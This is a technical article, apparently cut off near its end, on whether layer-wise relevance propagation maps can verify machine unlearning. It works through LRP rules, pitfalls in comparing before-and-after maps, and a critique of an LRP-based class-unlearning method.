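# Layer-wise relevance propagation as a check on machine unlearning

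## What the before-and-after check is meant to show

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain content. This may be needed because a person invokes the European "right to be forgotten", a licence lapses, or a developer finds that some of the training data was wrong. Deleting the files does not affect a model that has already learned from them, so the model itself has to be changed and then checked. One proposed check is to compare attribution maps from before and after unlearning. An attribution map scores each part of an input by its contribution to one output of the model. If the high scores lay on the forgotten content before unlearning and lie elsewhere afterwards, the model appears to have stopped relying on that content. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one method for producing these maps, and it works by passing an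 output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Suppose a neural network counts people, bicycles and vehicles in footage from a camera above a harbour front. For a frame showing a person beside a bicycle, it returns two. If a regulator then rules that the network must stop counting people but keep counting bicycles and vehicles, the correct count for that frame becomes one. *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* (Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues, 2024) posed this problem with real thermal footage and proposed attribution maps as the test of success.

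### What counts as forgetting

The forget set is the training data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. *Silver Linings in the Shadows* (2024) distinguishes three tasks by what must be removed. Sample unlearning removes the influence of particular examples, such as one customer's photographs. Class unlearning removes a whole output category, such as every image labeled "dog". Feature unlearning suppresses an attribute or pattern that appears in many inputs.

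The harbour problem is closest to feature unlearning. People appear in the same frames as the bicycles the network still has to count, so its owner cannot throw those frames away. Pujol Vidal and colleagues changed the labels instead. Each original label was the sum of humans, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles, and the new label left out the humans.

The yardstick for success is the retrained model, which developers train from scratch without the forget set. Such a model cannot carry any influence of the forget set because it never met it. Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every request, so most unlearning methods edit the existing model and try to land close to where retraining would have landed. Closeness has to be a matter of probabilities, since two training runs with different random seeds give slightly different weights. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We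 Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, reproduce a standard definition by Neel and colleagues. For every set R of possible models,

P(retraining gives a model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearning gives a model in R) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce models with the same distribution. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, call that exact unlearning and anything looser approximate. For the harbour, the reference is a network that learns from scratch on the relabelled frames. It has seen plenty of people, but no label has ever rewarded it for counting one.

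A model can forget an example in this sense and still classify it correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of removing two circles and a star from a dataset of shapes. A model retrained on the rest still classifies the two circles correctly, because it learns from the many other circles, but it gets the star wrong. They would call removing the listed examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept behind them. The two goals are the same when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as it does in class unlearning.

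Accuracy on the forget set is therefore a poor measure of unlearning. In sample unlearning, a high score may be right. In class unlearning, a score near zero is right but easy to achieve. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) made a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, forget one class by training it on random labels for that class. Its accuracy on the class fell to 0.00%. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's last-layer features, recognised the class 92.49% of the time, against 77.35% for a retrained model. The paper also proves that, under idealised assumptions about the original network, adjusting the final layer alone can produce a negligible score. *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses LRP to choose which neurons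 to disconnect, and avoids the output layer because disturbing only that layer would suppress an answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

Accuracy also leaves out most of a model's output. When a classifier is retrained without a class and then given an image from it, it divides its probability among the remaining classes, with more going to similar ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that existing methods lower the forgotten class's probability without accounting for this pattern, so an attacker can detect the unlearned samples.

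The harbour network could go on detecting people exactly as before and subtract them at the end, and its count would be right in every frame. We could not use accuracy to distinguish this network from one that has lost its human patterns. Pujol Vidal and colleagues used attribution to find out whether such patterns are really gone or "merely re-mapped through different layers".

### What an attribution map contains

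Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into contributions from the input's features. Write f(x) for the model's output on input x, and f(x′) for its output on some reference input x′, such as a blank frame. Most additive methods aim for contributions φ that sum to the difference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

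If the network counts zero objects in the blank frame, a relevance map of its original answer, two, might place 1.0 on the person, 0.9 on the bicycle and 0.1 on the background. After unlearning, the map should ideally place about 0 on the person and about 1 on the bicycle.

Each relevance map explains one output of the network. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, an introduction from one of the groups that developed the method, notes that one can compute a heatmap for any possible prediction, including predictions the network did not make. This matters for class unlearning because the edited network may never predict the forgotten class again but, unless the edit deletes that output, still computes a raw score for the class, called a logit. One can draw a map for that logit. A map for the class the network now predicts explains a different output, and the two maps can differ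 for the same image.

Papers on these maps often describe a network as "attending to" or "focusing on" a region, meaning that the region supplies evidence for the output. Attention weights are a different quantity. They are part of transformers, the network design behind language models and many image models, and they set how much each token (a word or an image patch) draws on the others within a layer. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class, because attention weights leave out the nonlinear transformations and the shortcut connections around each layer. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention with importance in text models by correlating attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when one word is left out.

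### From a changed map to absent content

Written out, the check is a chain of inferences:

1. The map changed: the scores on the person have fallen, and those on the bicycle have not.
2. So the evidence for the output changed.
3. So the model no longer uses the forgotten content.
4. So the content is gone.

Only the changed map is an observation. Everything after it needs an argument.

If the count falls from two to one and the blank frame still gives zero, contributions that used to sum to two must now sum to one, so some scores must fall regardless of what changed inside the network. Where they fall is informative, but it depends partly on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Using the same method for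 both maps prevents such disagreements from being mistaken for a change in the model. It does not help if the method misses the person, since it will probably do so in both maps.

A relevance map is not enough to show that the model no longer uses the person. That is a causal claim, meaning that painting the person out of the frame would not change the count. Most attribution methods do not measure the effect of such an intervention. They compute contributions relative to a reference, and Sarpong and Commey count confusing the two among the main sources of misreading. The claim also applies to every frame the camera will ever record, while a map covers only one.

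A map may also change in the wrong way. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, show with internal representations that checking whether an edit did what retraining would have done requires a comparison with retrained models, because distance from the original model measures only how much the edit changed. They retrained ten models and measured similarity to them on a scale where 1 means identical geometry. On the forgotten class, a further retrained model scored 0.800 and the original model 0.580. A model edited with the unlearning method SCRUB scored 0.517, although its accuracy was 0.00% on the forgotten class and 98.98% on the rest. By this measure, the edit made the network less like a retrained model than it was at the start. Attribution maps are open to the same problem, so the edited model's map should be compared with a retrained model's.

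One also cannot infer the reference map by erasing the person from the old one. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove this for a small artificial dataset. Every input contains an easy cue that always matches the label. It also contains two numbers whose product has the same sign as the label in the retain set and the opposite sign in the forget set, scaled so that the two sets cancel out. A model trained on all the data learns only the easy cue. A model retrained without the forget set, which can be an arbitrarily small share of the data, comes to rely on the product instead, and the relative strength of the easy cue shrinks towards zero. The retrained model's evidence then lies on a feature that the original model never learned. The dataset was built to produce this result, so one should not expect such a clean switch at the harbour,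 but it shows that retraining does not always leave the same evidence minus the person.

The last step, from "not used" to "gone", conflates two properties. A model does not use some content for an output if removing the content would leave that output unchanged. It still stores the content if someone can read it from the model's internal activations. The harbour network detects people and then subtracts them, so it still stores this content but does not use it. Each person adds one and takes one away, so a map of net contributions shows nothing for that person, and painting the person out does not change the output.

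In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words, relies on the information it stores. Using BERT's activations, a probe could identify with 85.12% accuracy where phrases begin, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer. They deleted this information by training a linear probe, projecting out the direction it found, and repeating until no probe did better than guessing. BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21%. For fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe read with 89.50% accuracy, the same procedure cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, while deleting an equal number of random directions left it at 56.47%. BERT stored both kinds of information but, at that point in the network, relied only on parts of speech. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy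 did not correlate with how much BERT needed the property. They caution that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

Whether storage counts as a failure depends on what the regulator asked for. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) found that a probe on a retrained network's features recognised forgotten classes 75.50% of the time, against 4.61% for a randomly initialised network. This is because features accurate enough to separate the remaining classes also separate classes the network never saw. Retraining therefore removes the influence of the data but can leave the ability to recognise the forgotten class. The harbour network may even need some of that ability, if only to avoid mistaking a person for a bicycle. A regulator who wants the count to ignore people can accept this, but if the regulator wants no trace of people in the network, even the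 retrained model is the wrong standard.

Each step needs different evidence. To test whether a changed map reflects changed evidence, experimenters can alter the model's weights and check whether the map changes too, or plant a feature whose role they know. To test whether the model still uses the content, they can hide or delete it and watch the output. Comparison with a retrained model shows whether the change was the right one. Testing whether the model still stores the content requires probes, or attempts to reteach it with a few examples, because an attribution map starts from an output and cannot show stored content that doesn't affect that output.

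## How LRP computes a map, and how maps from two models are compared

LRP works back to the input layer by layer, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a = 1 for a person in the frame and b = 1 for a bicycle. One hidden unit responds to the person, h₁ = 2a, and another responds to the bicycle, h₂ = b. The output score is y = h₁ + h₂ = 3, so LRP starts with a relevance of 3. It divides this between the hidden units in proportion to their contributions, giving 2 to h₁ and 1 to h₂. Each hidden unit has a single input, so its relevance passes to that input unchanged. The finished map puts 2 on the person and 1 on the bicycle, or 67% and 33% of the total.

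In a classifier, the starting score is normally the logit of one class, which is the class's score before the softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, uses this score. The probability of "dog" also depends on the logit for "cat", so a map of the probability would mix evidence for dogs with evidence against cats.

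### The basic rule and conservation

Most neurons have many inputs. Write x_j for the activation of neuron j, w_jk for the weight on its connection to neuron k, and c_k for neuron k's bias term. Neuron k adds up

z_k = Σ_j x_j w_jk + c_k

and applies an activation function, most often a ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. If neuron k has relevance R_k, the basic rule, also known as LRP-0, gives neuron j

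R_j = Σ_k (x_j w_jk / z_k) · R_k.

The fraction is neuron j's share of the weighted sum. Neuron j usually feeds several neurons, so it receives relevance from all of them. It receives much relevance only if it is active and has strong connections to neurons that contribute to the output. A pattern that is clearly present in the image can therefore score near zero if the network doesn't use it for this output.

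Without bias terms, the shares at each neuron add up to one and every layer holds the same total relevance. This is the conservation property, and it is the reason one can read the map as a division of the score. Bias terms weaken it. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs of neuron k together receive

R_k · (1 − c_k / z_k),

and the bias term takes the rest. If z_k is positive and the bias term is negative, the inputs receive more than R_k in total. The scores on a map can therefore add up to something other than the logit, even when the software has done everything correctly.

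Conservation does not guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues give the counterexample of splitting a linear classifier's score among its inputs according to the absolute size of their contributions. The total is right, but every input's relevance has the same sign as the prediction, so no part of the image can count as evidence against it. The basic rule avoids this by giving relevance of the opposite sign to inputs whose contributions oppose the overall sum. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, which is why there are now so many rules.

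### When the basic rule equals gradient times input

Gradient times input, a simpler attribution method, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP's basic rule gives exactly the same map.

The proof goes one layer at a time. Write g_k for the derivative of the output y with respect to x_k, and suppose that R_k = x_k g_k for every neuron in some layer. This holds at the output, where the relevance is y and the derivative is 1. If neuron k is active, its ReLU leaves the sum unchanged, so x_k = z_k and R_k / z_k = g_k. The basic rule then becomes

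R_j = x_j · Σ_k w_jk g_k.

By the chain rule, the sum over the active neurons is the derivative of y with respect to x_j, so R_j = x_j g_j. Inactive neurons have zero relevance, and the derivative through them is also zero. The same step works for every layer down to the input.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) derives this result for piecewise linear activations, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) states it for ReLU networks. The result holds only if the bias terms stay in the denominator and every layer uses the same rule.

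The equivalence shows two weaknesses of the basic rule. An input of zero always gets zero relevance, even if the network depends on its being zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes this as an implicit zero reference. In deep networks, the derivative can also change erratically between nearly identical inputs, which is called gradient shattering and makes the map noisy. Samek and colleagues recommend reserving the basic rule for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image classifier.

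### Rules for deep networks

The other common rules change how LRP computes each neuron's share. In the table, a superscript plus marks the positive part of a quantity, and a superscript minus marks the negative part. The sums run over all inputs of neuron k, counting its bias as an input.

| Rule | Share of R_k that goes to neuron j | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (LRP-0) | x_j w_jk / z_k | Follows the weighted sum exactly |
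| Epsilon | x_j w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) | Prevents huge scores when z_k is near zero |
| Gamma | x_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_i x_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) | Favours supporting evidence to reduce noise |
| Alpha-beta | α (x_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (x_i w_ik)⁺ − β (x_j w_jk)⁻ / Σ_i (x_i w_ik)⁻, with α − β = 1 | Sets the balance of supporting and opposing evidence |
| Z-plus | (x_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (x_i w_ik)⁺ | Keeps supporting evidence only (α = 1, β = 0) |

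The epsilon rule limits the large scores that the basic rule produces when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, so the basic rule turns a relevance of 1 into scores of 50 and −49. Adding ε = 0.1 to the sum halves these scores to 25 and −24.5. They now total 0.5 because the stabiliser ε absorbs the other half of the relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

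The gamma rule keeps opposing evidence but gives it less weight, and it approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. The alpha-beta rule treats supporting and opposing evidence separately. Bach and colleagues write this rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, while Samek and colleagues use the form in the table, so β has the opposite sign in the two papers.

How much the choice matters can be seen with a network that detects people and then subtracts them, like the imagined harbour network that keeps its person detector. Add a third hidden unit to the small network, h₃ = 2a, with an output weight of −1. The score is now y = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and it depends only on the bicycle. Using each rule at the output layer and the basic rule below it gives these maps:

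| Rule at the output layer | Person | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z-plus | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All four maps conserve the score. The basic map correctly shows that painting the person out of the frame would not change the score. The z-plus map shows that a person detector still feeds the output, but it doesn't show the subtraction. The basic map is therefore more useful here for an auditor checking whether the person affects the score. An auditor looking for leftover detectors would learn more from z-plus, although its maps can be insensitive to changes in later layers.

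Most people use a composite, which applies different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues justify this with deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each neuron by a linear function around a reference point. The basic rule corresponds to a reference point at the origin, far from the actual activations, and the epsilon and gamma rules move it closer to them. Samek and colleagues suggest epsilon for the upper, fully connected layers and gamma or alpha-beta for the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns.

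Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) gives a full set of rules for VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers. It uses the basic rule at the top, epsilon in the middle, and gamma with γ = 0.25 nearer the input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses epsilon with ε = 1 in the classification layer and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers.

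Pixels need a rule of their own, since their values can be negative and a dark pixel can be evidence too. Montavon uses the z^B rule for them. If l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest values pixel i can take, the rule replaces each contribution x_i w_ij with

x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻,

and then computes shares as before. In a map of a handwritten 3, the rule puts positive relevance on two empty strips beside the digit. Ink there would probably have turned the 3 into an 8. The basic rule would give those strips nothing if black were coded as zero.

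These recipes also differ in smaller ways, such as how they handle the max-pooling layers that some networks use to keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations. Samek and colleagues send all the relevance to the largest activation, whereas Montavon spreads it as though the layer took an average. "We used LRP" is therefore an incomplete description of a method, and maps from two papers that give only this description may not be comparable.

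### Attention layers

Transformers contain operations that do not fit the weighted-sum formula. An attention layer applies a softmax to scores that compare the tokens, which gives the attention weights A. It then uses A to average the value vectors V, so its output is the product AV. Both A and V depend on the input, so it isn't obvious how to divide the relevance between them.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add rules for these operations. For the product AV, their method first divides relevance among the individual products in the sum, as the epsilon rule would. It then gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. For the softmax, a score x_i receives

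R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i · Σ_j R′_j),

where s_i is the softmax output and R′ is the relevance arriving from above. This rule deliberately lets some relevance go. A softmax over N scores returns 1/N even when every score is zero, and Achtibat and colleagues treat that default as a kind of bias term. On a question about Mount Everest, their relevance values stayed between −4 and 4. Two earlier approaches that forced the softmax to conserve relevance produced values as large as 10¹⁵. For normalisation layers, which rescale activations, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance straight through.

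The AttnLRP paper tested the maps by removing parts of an input in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the area between the two curves of model confidence. On a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and gradient times input scored 0.80. CP-LRP, an earlier variant by Ali and colleagues that holds the attention weights fixed and sends all relevance through the values, scored 2.53. Most of the gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP came from the choice of rule in the ordinary layers, because CP-LRP scored 6.06 when it also used the gamma rule. When the language model LLaMa 2-7b predicted words from Wikipedia, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP scored 7.85.

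CP-LRP does better on a different test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared maps with the change in output when one feature at a time is removed. On two sentiment datasets, CP-LRP agreed with this measure better than AttnLRP did in BERT, with most of the benefit in the middle and later layers. *Revisiting LRP* points out that both approaches ignore positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence, and so break conservation. Because no LRP rule for transformers is settled yet, a study that compares a transformer before and after unlearning should at least check whether its result holds under both AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

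### The small network after unlearning

If an unlearning method cuts the output weight of h₁ from 1 to 0.2 in the original small network, where y = h₁ + h₂ = 3, the score falls to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The map now assigns 0.4 (29%) to the person and 1 (71%) to the bicycle. The before-and-after check is meant to detect this shift, which reflects a real change in the model: painting the person out used to lower the score by 2 and now lowers it by only 0.4.

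The edit made the output depend less on the person but did not change how the network represents the person. h₁ still equals 2 when a person is in the frame and 0 otherwise, so anyone with access to the hidden units can tell perfectly whether a person is present. Restoring a single weight brings back the old behaviour.

LRP can reveal part of this because it assigns relevance to hidden units as well as to the input. The relevance of h₁ fell from 2 to 0.4 while its activation stayed at 2, so the edit must have changed what happens after h₁. If the edit had destroyed the detector, the activation would have fallen too. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) finds that in real networks a unit's activation does not always correspond to its usefulness for the prediction. The paper also points out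 that an ordinary map shows where the evidence lies but not which feature the network found there. In the harbour example, high scores where a rider's hands meet the handlebars could come from either the person or the bicycle. The paper's method separates the map by hidden channel, which can help tell such cases apart. However, a unit-by-unit comparison only works between the original model and its edited copy, because the units of a retrained model have no fixed counterparts in the original.

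Now restore the weight to 1 and suppose that the unlearning method adds an output bias term of −4 instead. The score becomes 3 − 4 = −1. The output has dropped below zero, but nothing about the processing of the person or the bicycle has changed, and painting out the person still lowers the score by 2. What the map looks like depends on how the software handles the bias term:

| Network and treatment of the bias term | Score y | Person | Bicycle |
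|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Output weight of h₁ cut to 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Bias term of −4 takes its own share | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bias term of −4 left out of the denominator | −1 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Bias term of −4 spread equally over h₁ and h₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If the software assigns the bias term its own share, the bias term receives −4, and h₁ and h₂ keep their scores of 2 and 1. If the software leaves the bias term out of the denominator, h₁ receives 2/3 of −1 and h₂ receives 1/3 of −1. Both scores turn negative but keep the same 67-to-33 proportion. Achtibat and colleagues warn of these sign flips in their appendix. The z-plus rule gives the same result here because it discards the negative bias term.

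Spreading the bias term over the inputs, which Bach and colleagues mention as an option, is the most misleading choice. Each hidden unit gets half of −4, so the person's score becomes 2 − 2 = 0. The map then appears to show perfect forgetting of the person, although the only change to the network is a constant that does not depend on the input. With a different bias term, the score would not be exactly zero, but it would still change for a reason unrelated to the person.

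### Comparing two maps

The two maps should explain the same output, but in class unlearning it is easy to compare maps for different classes by mistake. In Montavon's example, VGG-16 assigns a photograph of a castle logits of 11.029 for "castle", 9.522 for "church" and 9.401 for "monastery". Suppose an edit lowers only the castle logit, so that the network now predicts "church". Comparing the old castle map with the new church map would mostly reveal differences between castles and churches, which existed before the edit. Seeing what happened to the forgotten class requires the castle map from both models. Comparing their church maps would show whether the edit also changed the evidence for "church".

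The logit of a forgotten class can be negative, and some software was not written to explain negative logits. In the tutorial's section on handwritten digits, Montavon applies a ReLU to the output scores and notes that this makes no difference for positive ones. With a score of −1, however, the ReLU would set the starting relevance to zero and make the whole map blank, which someone could easily mistake for successful unlearning. Even without such a ReLU, the size of a logit is hard to interpret on its own, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It helps to report the class's probability next to its map.

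Normalising each map separately can make relevance seem to change when it has not. Bach and colleagues describe the common practice of dividing each map by its largest absolute score so that the colours fill the available range. This turns the original small network's scores of 2 for the person and 1 for the bicycle into 1 and 0.5. The scores after the weight cut stay at 0.4 and 1. The bicycle's relevance seems to have doubled, although it was 1 both times. Bach and colleagues also describe global normalisation, which uses one maximum for a whole set of images and preserves relative magnitudes. Applied to this pair of models, it would divide both maps by 2, giving 1 and 0.5 before the cut and 0.2 and 0.5 after it, so the person's score falls and the bicycle's stays the same.

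Percentages have the same problem, since a fall in one share forces the others up. They can show whether the balance of evidence has shifted, but they can hide a suppressed output. For example, dividing −0.67 and −0.33 by their total of −1 gives 67% and 33%, the same shares as in the original network. Reporting raw scores on a common scale alongside the shares would let a reader distinguish a weaker output from a change in how the evidence is divided.

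The signs of relevance scores cause similar problems. For the overlays in one experiment, Samek and colleagues take the absolute value of the relevance and blur the result, which makes the map easier to look at but removes the difference between support and opposition. Taking the absolute values of the map of −0.67 and −0.33 and then rescaling them gives a map identical to the original network's. Adding up signed scores over a region also loses information, because strong positive and negative scores inside the outline of a person can cancel out. Reporting the positive and negative totals for each region separately is safer. A negative total should also be reported with the treatment of bias terms, which affects its meaning. If the bias term takes its own share at the output, negative relevance marks an input that lowers the score, but if the bias term is left out, negative relevance may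 only mean that the whole score is below zero.

Finally, both maps must use the same rule with the same parameters. In the middle layers of VGG-16, Montavon sets ε to a quarter of the typical size of the layer's sums. An edited network has different sums, so the same code applies a different ε to it. A fixed ε can still affect the two maps differently. With ε = 0.1 at the output of the small network, the stabiliser absorbs about 3% of the relevance when the score is 3 and about 7% when the score is 1.4. These effects are small here, but they grow as unlearning pushes a logit towards zero. Repeating the comparison with a few values of ε would show whether they matter.

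Even the same rule can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. You et al. show this with the product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, using the equal split that AttnLRP applies to products. A network that multiplies the first two numbers first gives them relevance 6 each and the third 12. A network that multiplies the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. The maps differ even though setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks.

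Editing a model's weights normally doesn't change its order of operations, so this particular problem should rarely affect a before-and-after pair. It matters more when an unlearning method adds layers or when the developer simplifies the network afterwards. The ordinary rules can also produce different maps for networks that behave identically. The network that detects people and then subtracts that signal computes y = b, and so does a network that never detected people. Gradient times input gives both the same map, because the derivative depends only on the function. Z-plus puts 67% of the relevance on the person in the first network and none in the second.

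A difference between the edited model's map and a retrained model's map may reflect leftover content from the forget set, or just another way of computing the same answer. Retraining several models from different random seeds and mapping them all with the same rule would show how much maps can differ among networks that were never trained on the forget set.

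## Comparisons by eye: maps of forgotten and retained classes

Few published comparisons include maps from retrained models. Researchers usually draw maps for a handful of images before and after unlearning and describe what looks different. Chang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind with LRP. They used LRP to choose which neurons to remove from a classifier, and then to draw maps of the classifier before and after the edit.

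### Choosing neurons with LRP

Chang and colleagues' method needs images of the class to be forgotten, but not the ones the network trained on. They took these images from the test sets, using 36 images of the digit 1 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 33 images of one class for mini-ImageNet (photographs). For each image, they ran LRP with the epsilon rule and listed the N neurons with the highest relevance in one fully connected layer near the output. They then ranked the neurons by how many lists each appeared on, so that a neuron relevant to a single image would rank below one that helps with most images of the class. They set the neurons' incoming weights to zero, starting from the top of the ranking. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero gives the same output for every image, so it can no longer help to tell classes apart.

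The method needs no further training, and on MNIST it took 0.68 seconds, compared with 71.37 seconds for retraining. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class, then on the retained classes. The last column gives the approximate share of the layer that Chang and colleagues had to cut before accuracy on the forgotten class levelled off.

| Dataset | Network | Original | Edited | Retrained | Share cut |
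|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ALLCNN | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.97 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.96 | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.01 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 10% |
| mini-ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.83 | 10% |

The edited networks have almost the same accuracy as retrained ones. Chang and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's output probabilities whether an image was in its training data. The attack failed to recognise between 99% and 100% of the forgotten images. However, this measure can be badly wrong. When they added Gaussian noise to the relevant neurons of the mini-ImageNet network instead of cutting them off, the attack again missed every forgotten image, even though the network still classified 91% of the forgotten class correctly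 and got the retained classes wrong.

They repeated the edit with four LRP rules: epsilon, gamma combined with epsilon, and alpha-beta with two settings. The choice hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10, with N = 200, all four rules left an accuracy of 0.67 on the forgotten class after a 10% cut and 0.11 after a 20% cut. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is versatile, but the agreement follows from the formulas if the layer feeds the output directly. Relevance then starts at one class c and passes through one set of weights. For a neuron that supports the class, each rule gives

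R_j = x_j w_jc · (a factor that is the same for all supporting neurons).

When the class score is positive, the four rules therefore rank the supporting neurons in the same order. This agreement doesn't carry over to the maps, because relevance passes through many more layers to reach the pixels.

Two other attribution methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did give different results. They estimate from data which input patterns a neuron responds to. On MNIST, a 20% cut chosen with the epsilon rule reduced accuracy on the digit 1 to 0.001, while a cut of the same size chosen with the basic version of PatternAttribution left it at 0.83. This is the paper's best evidence that LRP found neurons the class depends on, because it shows that cutting an arbitrary fifth of the layer would not have been enough.

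### What the maps showed

In the maps, red pixels have positive relevance and blue pixels have negative relevance. For the forgotten digit on MNIST, Chang and colleagues saw noticeably more blue after the edit, although they wrote that the network "still extracts the main information from the image". On CIFAR-10, more pixels had changed in relevance, especially under the epsilon, gamma and alpha1beta0 (also called z-plus) rules. On mini-ImageNet, they saw significant changes in detail. On CIFAR-100, the maps changed little even though accuracy on the forgotten class had fallen from 0.96 to 0.01.

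The main shape of the digit survives, which is unsurprising because the edit changes one fully connected layer. The layers before it are unchanged, so an image of a 1 produces the same convolutional features in both networks, which differ only in how they use those features.

The maps for retained classes showed almost no change on any dataset. Chang and colleagues say this is because the edit left the paths for those classes undisturbed, but their own count of shared neurons makes that doubtful. They compared the most relevant neurons for ten classes on each dataset and found that the two most similar classes shared 43% of them on MNIST, 45% on CIFAR-10, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 47% on mini-ImageNet. One neuron in the mini-ImageNet network was among the most relevant for nine of the ten classes.

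Forgetting one class of such a pair would remove many of the neurons that the other class relies on, so an accurate map of the other class should change. Perhaps the retained classes in the figures shared few neurons with the forgotten one, or perhaps the change was too small to see. We can't tell which from the average accuracy on retained classes. With the 1,000 classes that Chang and colleagues report for mini-ImageNet, a single retained class could lose all its accuracy and lower the average by only about 0.001.

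They also did not score the maps. Their descriptions, "noticeably more", "relatively small" and "significant", do not show whether the mini-ImageNet maps changed twice or ten times as much as the CIFAR-100 maps. Even a simple number, such as the share of total absolute relevance that is negative, averaged over all test images of the class, would have allowed a comparison. Pujol Vidal and colleagues did score their maps, which makes their comparison easier to evaluate.

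### What the blue pixels mean

Chang and colleagues infer from the extra blue pixels that the information used for classification no longer follows its original path, and conclude that unlearning has succeeded. The path has changed because they cut it, but it is less clear whether the blue pixels show anything beyond that.

Suppose four neurons contribute 5, 4, −2 and −1 to the score for the digit 1. The score is 6, and negative relevance makes up 3 of the 12 units of absolute relevance, or 25%. The method cuts the neuron with the highest relevance, leaving 4, −2 and −1. The score falls to 1, and the negative share rises to 3 of 7, or 43%. If the software scales each map to its largest value, the strongest negative contribution also looks stronger, going from −0.4 to −0.5. The map has more blue because the edit removed evidence for the digit, not because the network gained evidence against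 it.

In this example, the blue pixels reflect only part of a real loss of supporting evidence. The score alone can also change the sign, as in the earlier example with a bias term of −4. Chang and colleagues describe starting LRP from the class's probability when the network outputs probabilities. A probability cannot be negative, but the basic rule still divides by the logit, so a negative logit would reverse the colours.

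The captions describe the maps as attributions of "the model's classification", which could also mean the class the network now predicts. If the edited network mistakes a 1 for a 7, the blue may only mark where the image doesn't look like a 7.

The maps that Chang and colleagues already drew could separate some of these readings. If every layer uses alpha1beta0, opposing evidence drops out and every pixel has the same sign as the starting score, so any blue must come from a negative starting score. For the epsilon maps, the class's logit and the totals of positive and negative relevance would be enough. A drop in the positive total with an unchanged negative total would indicate lost support, while a reversal of both signs would indicate that the starting score had changed sign.

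### Why the CIFAR-100 maps barely changed

For CIFAR-100, Chang and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many classes has less redundancy, meaning that fewer neurons carry the same information about each class. Cutting a few neurons would then be enough to make the network forget a class, and the map would change little because most neurons remain.

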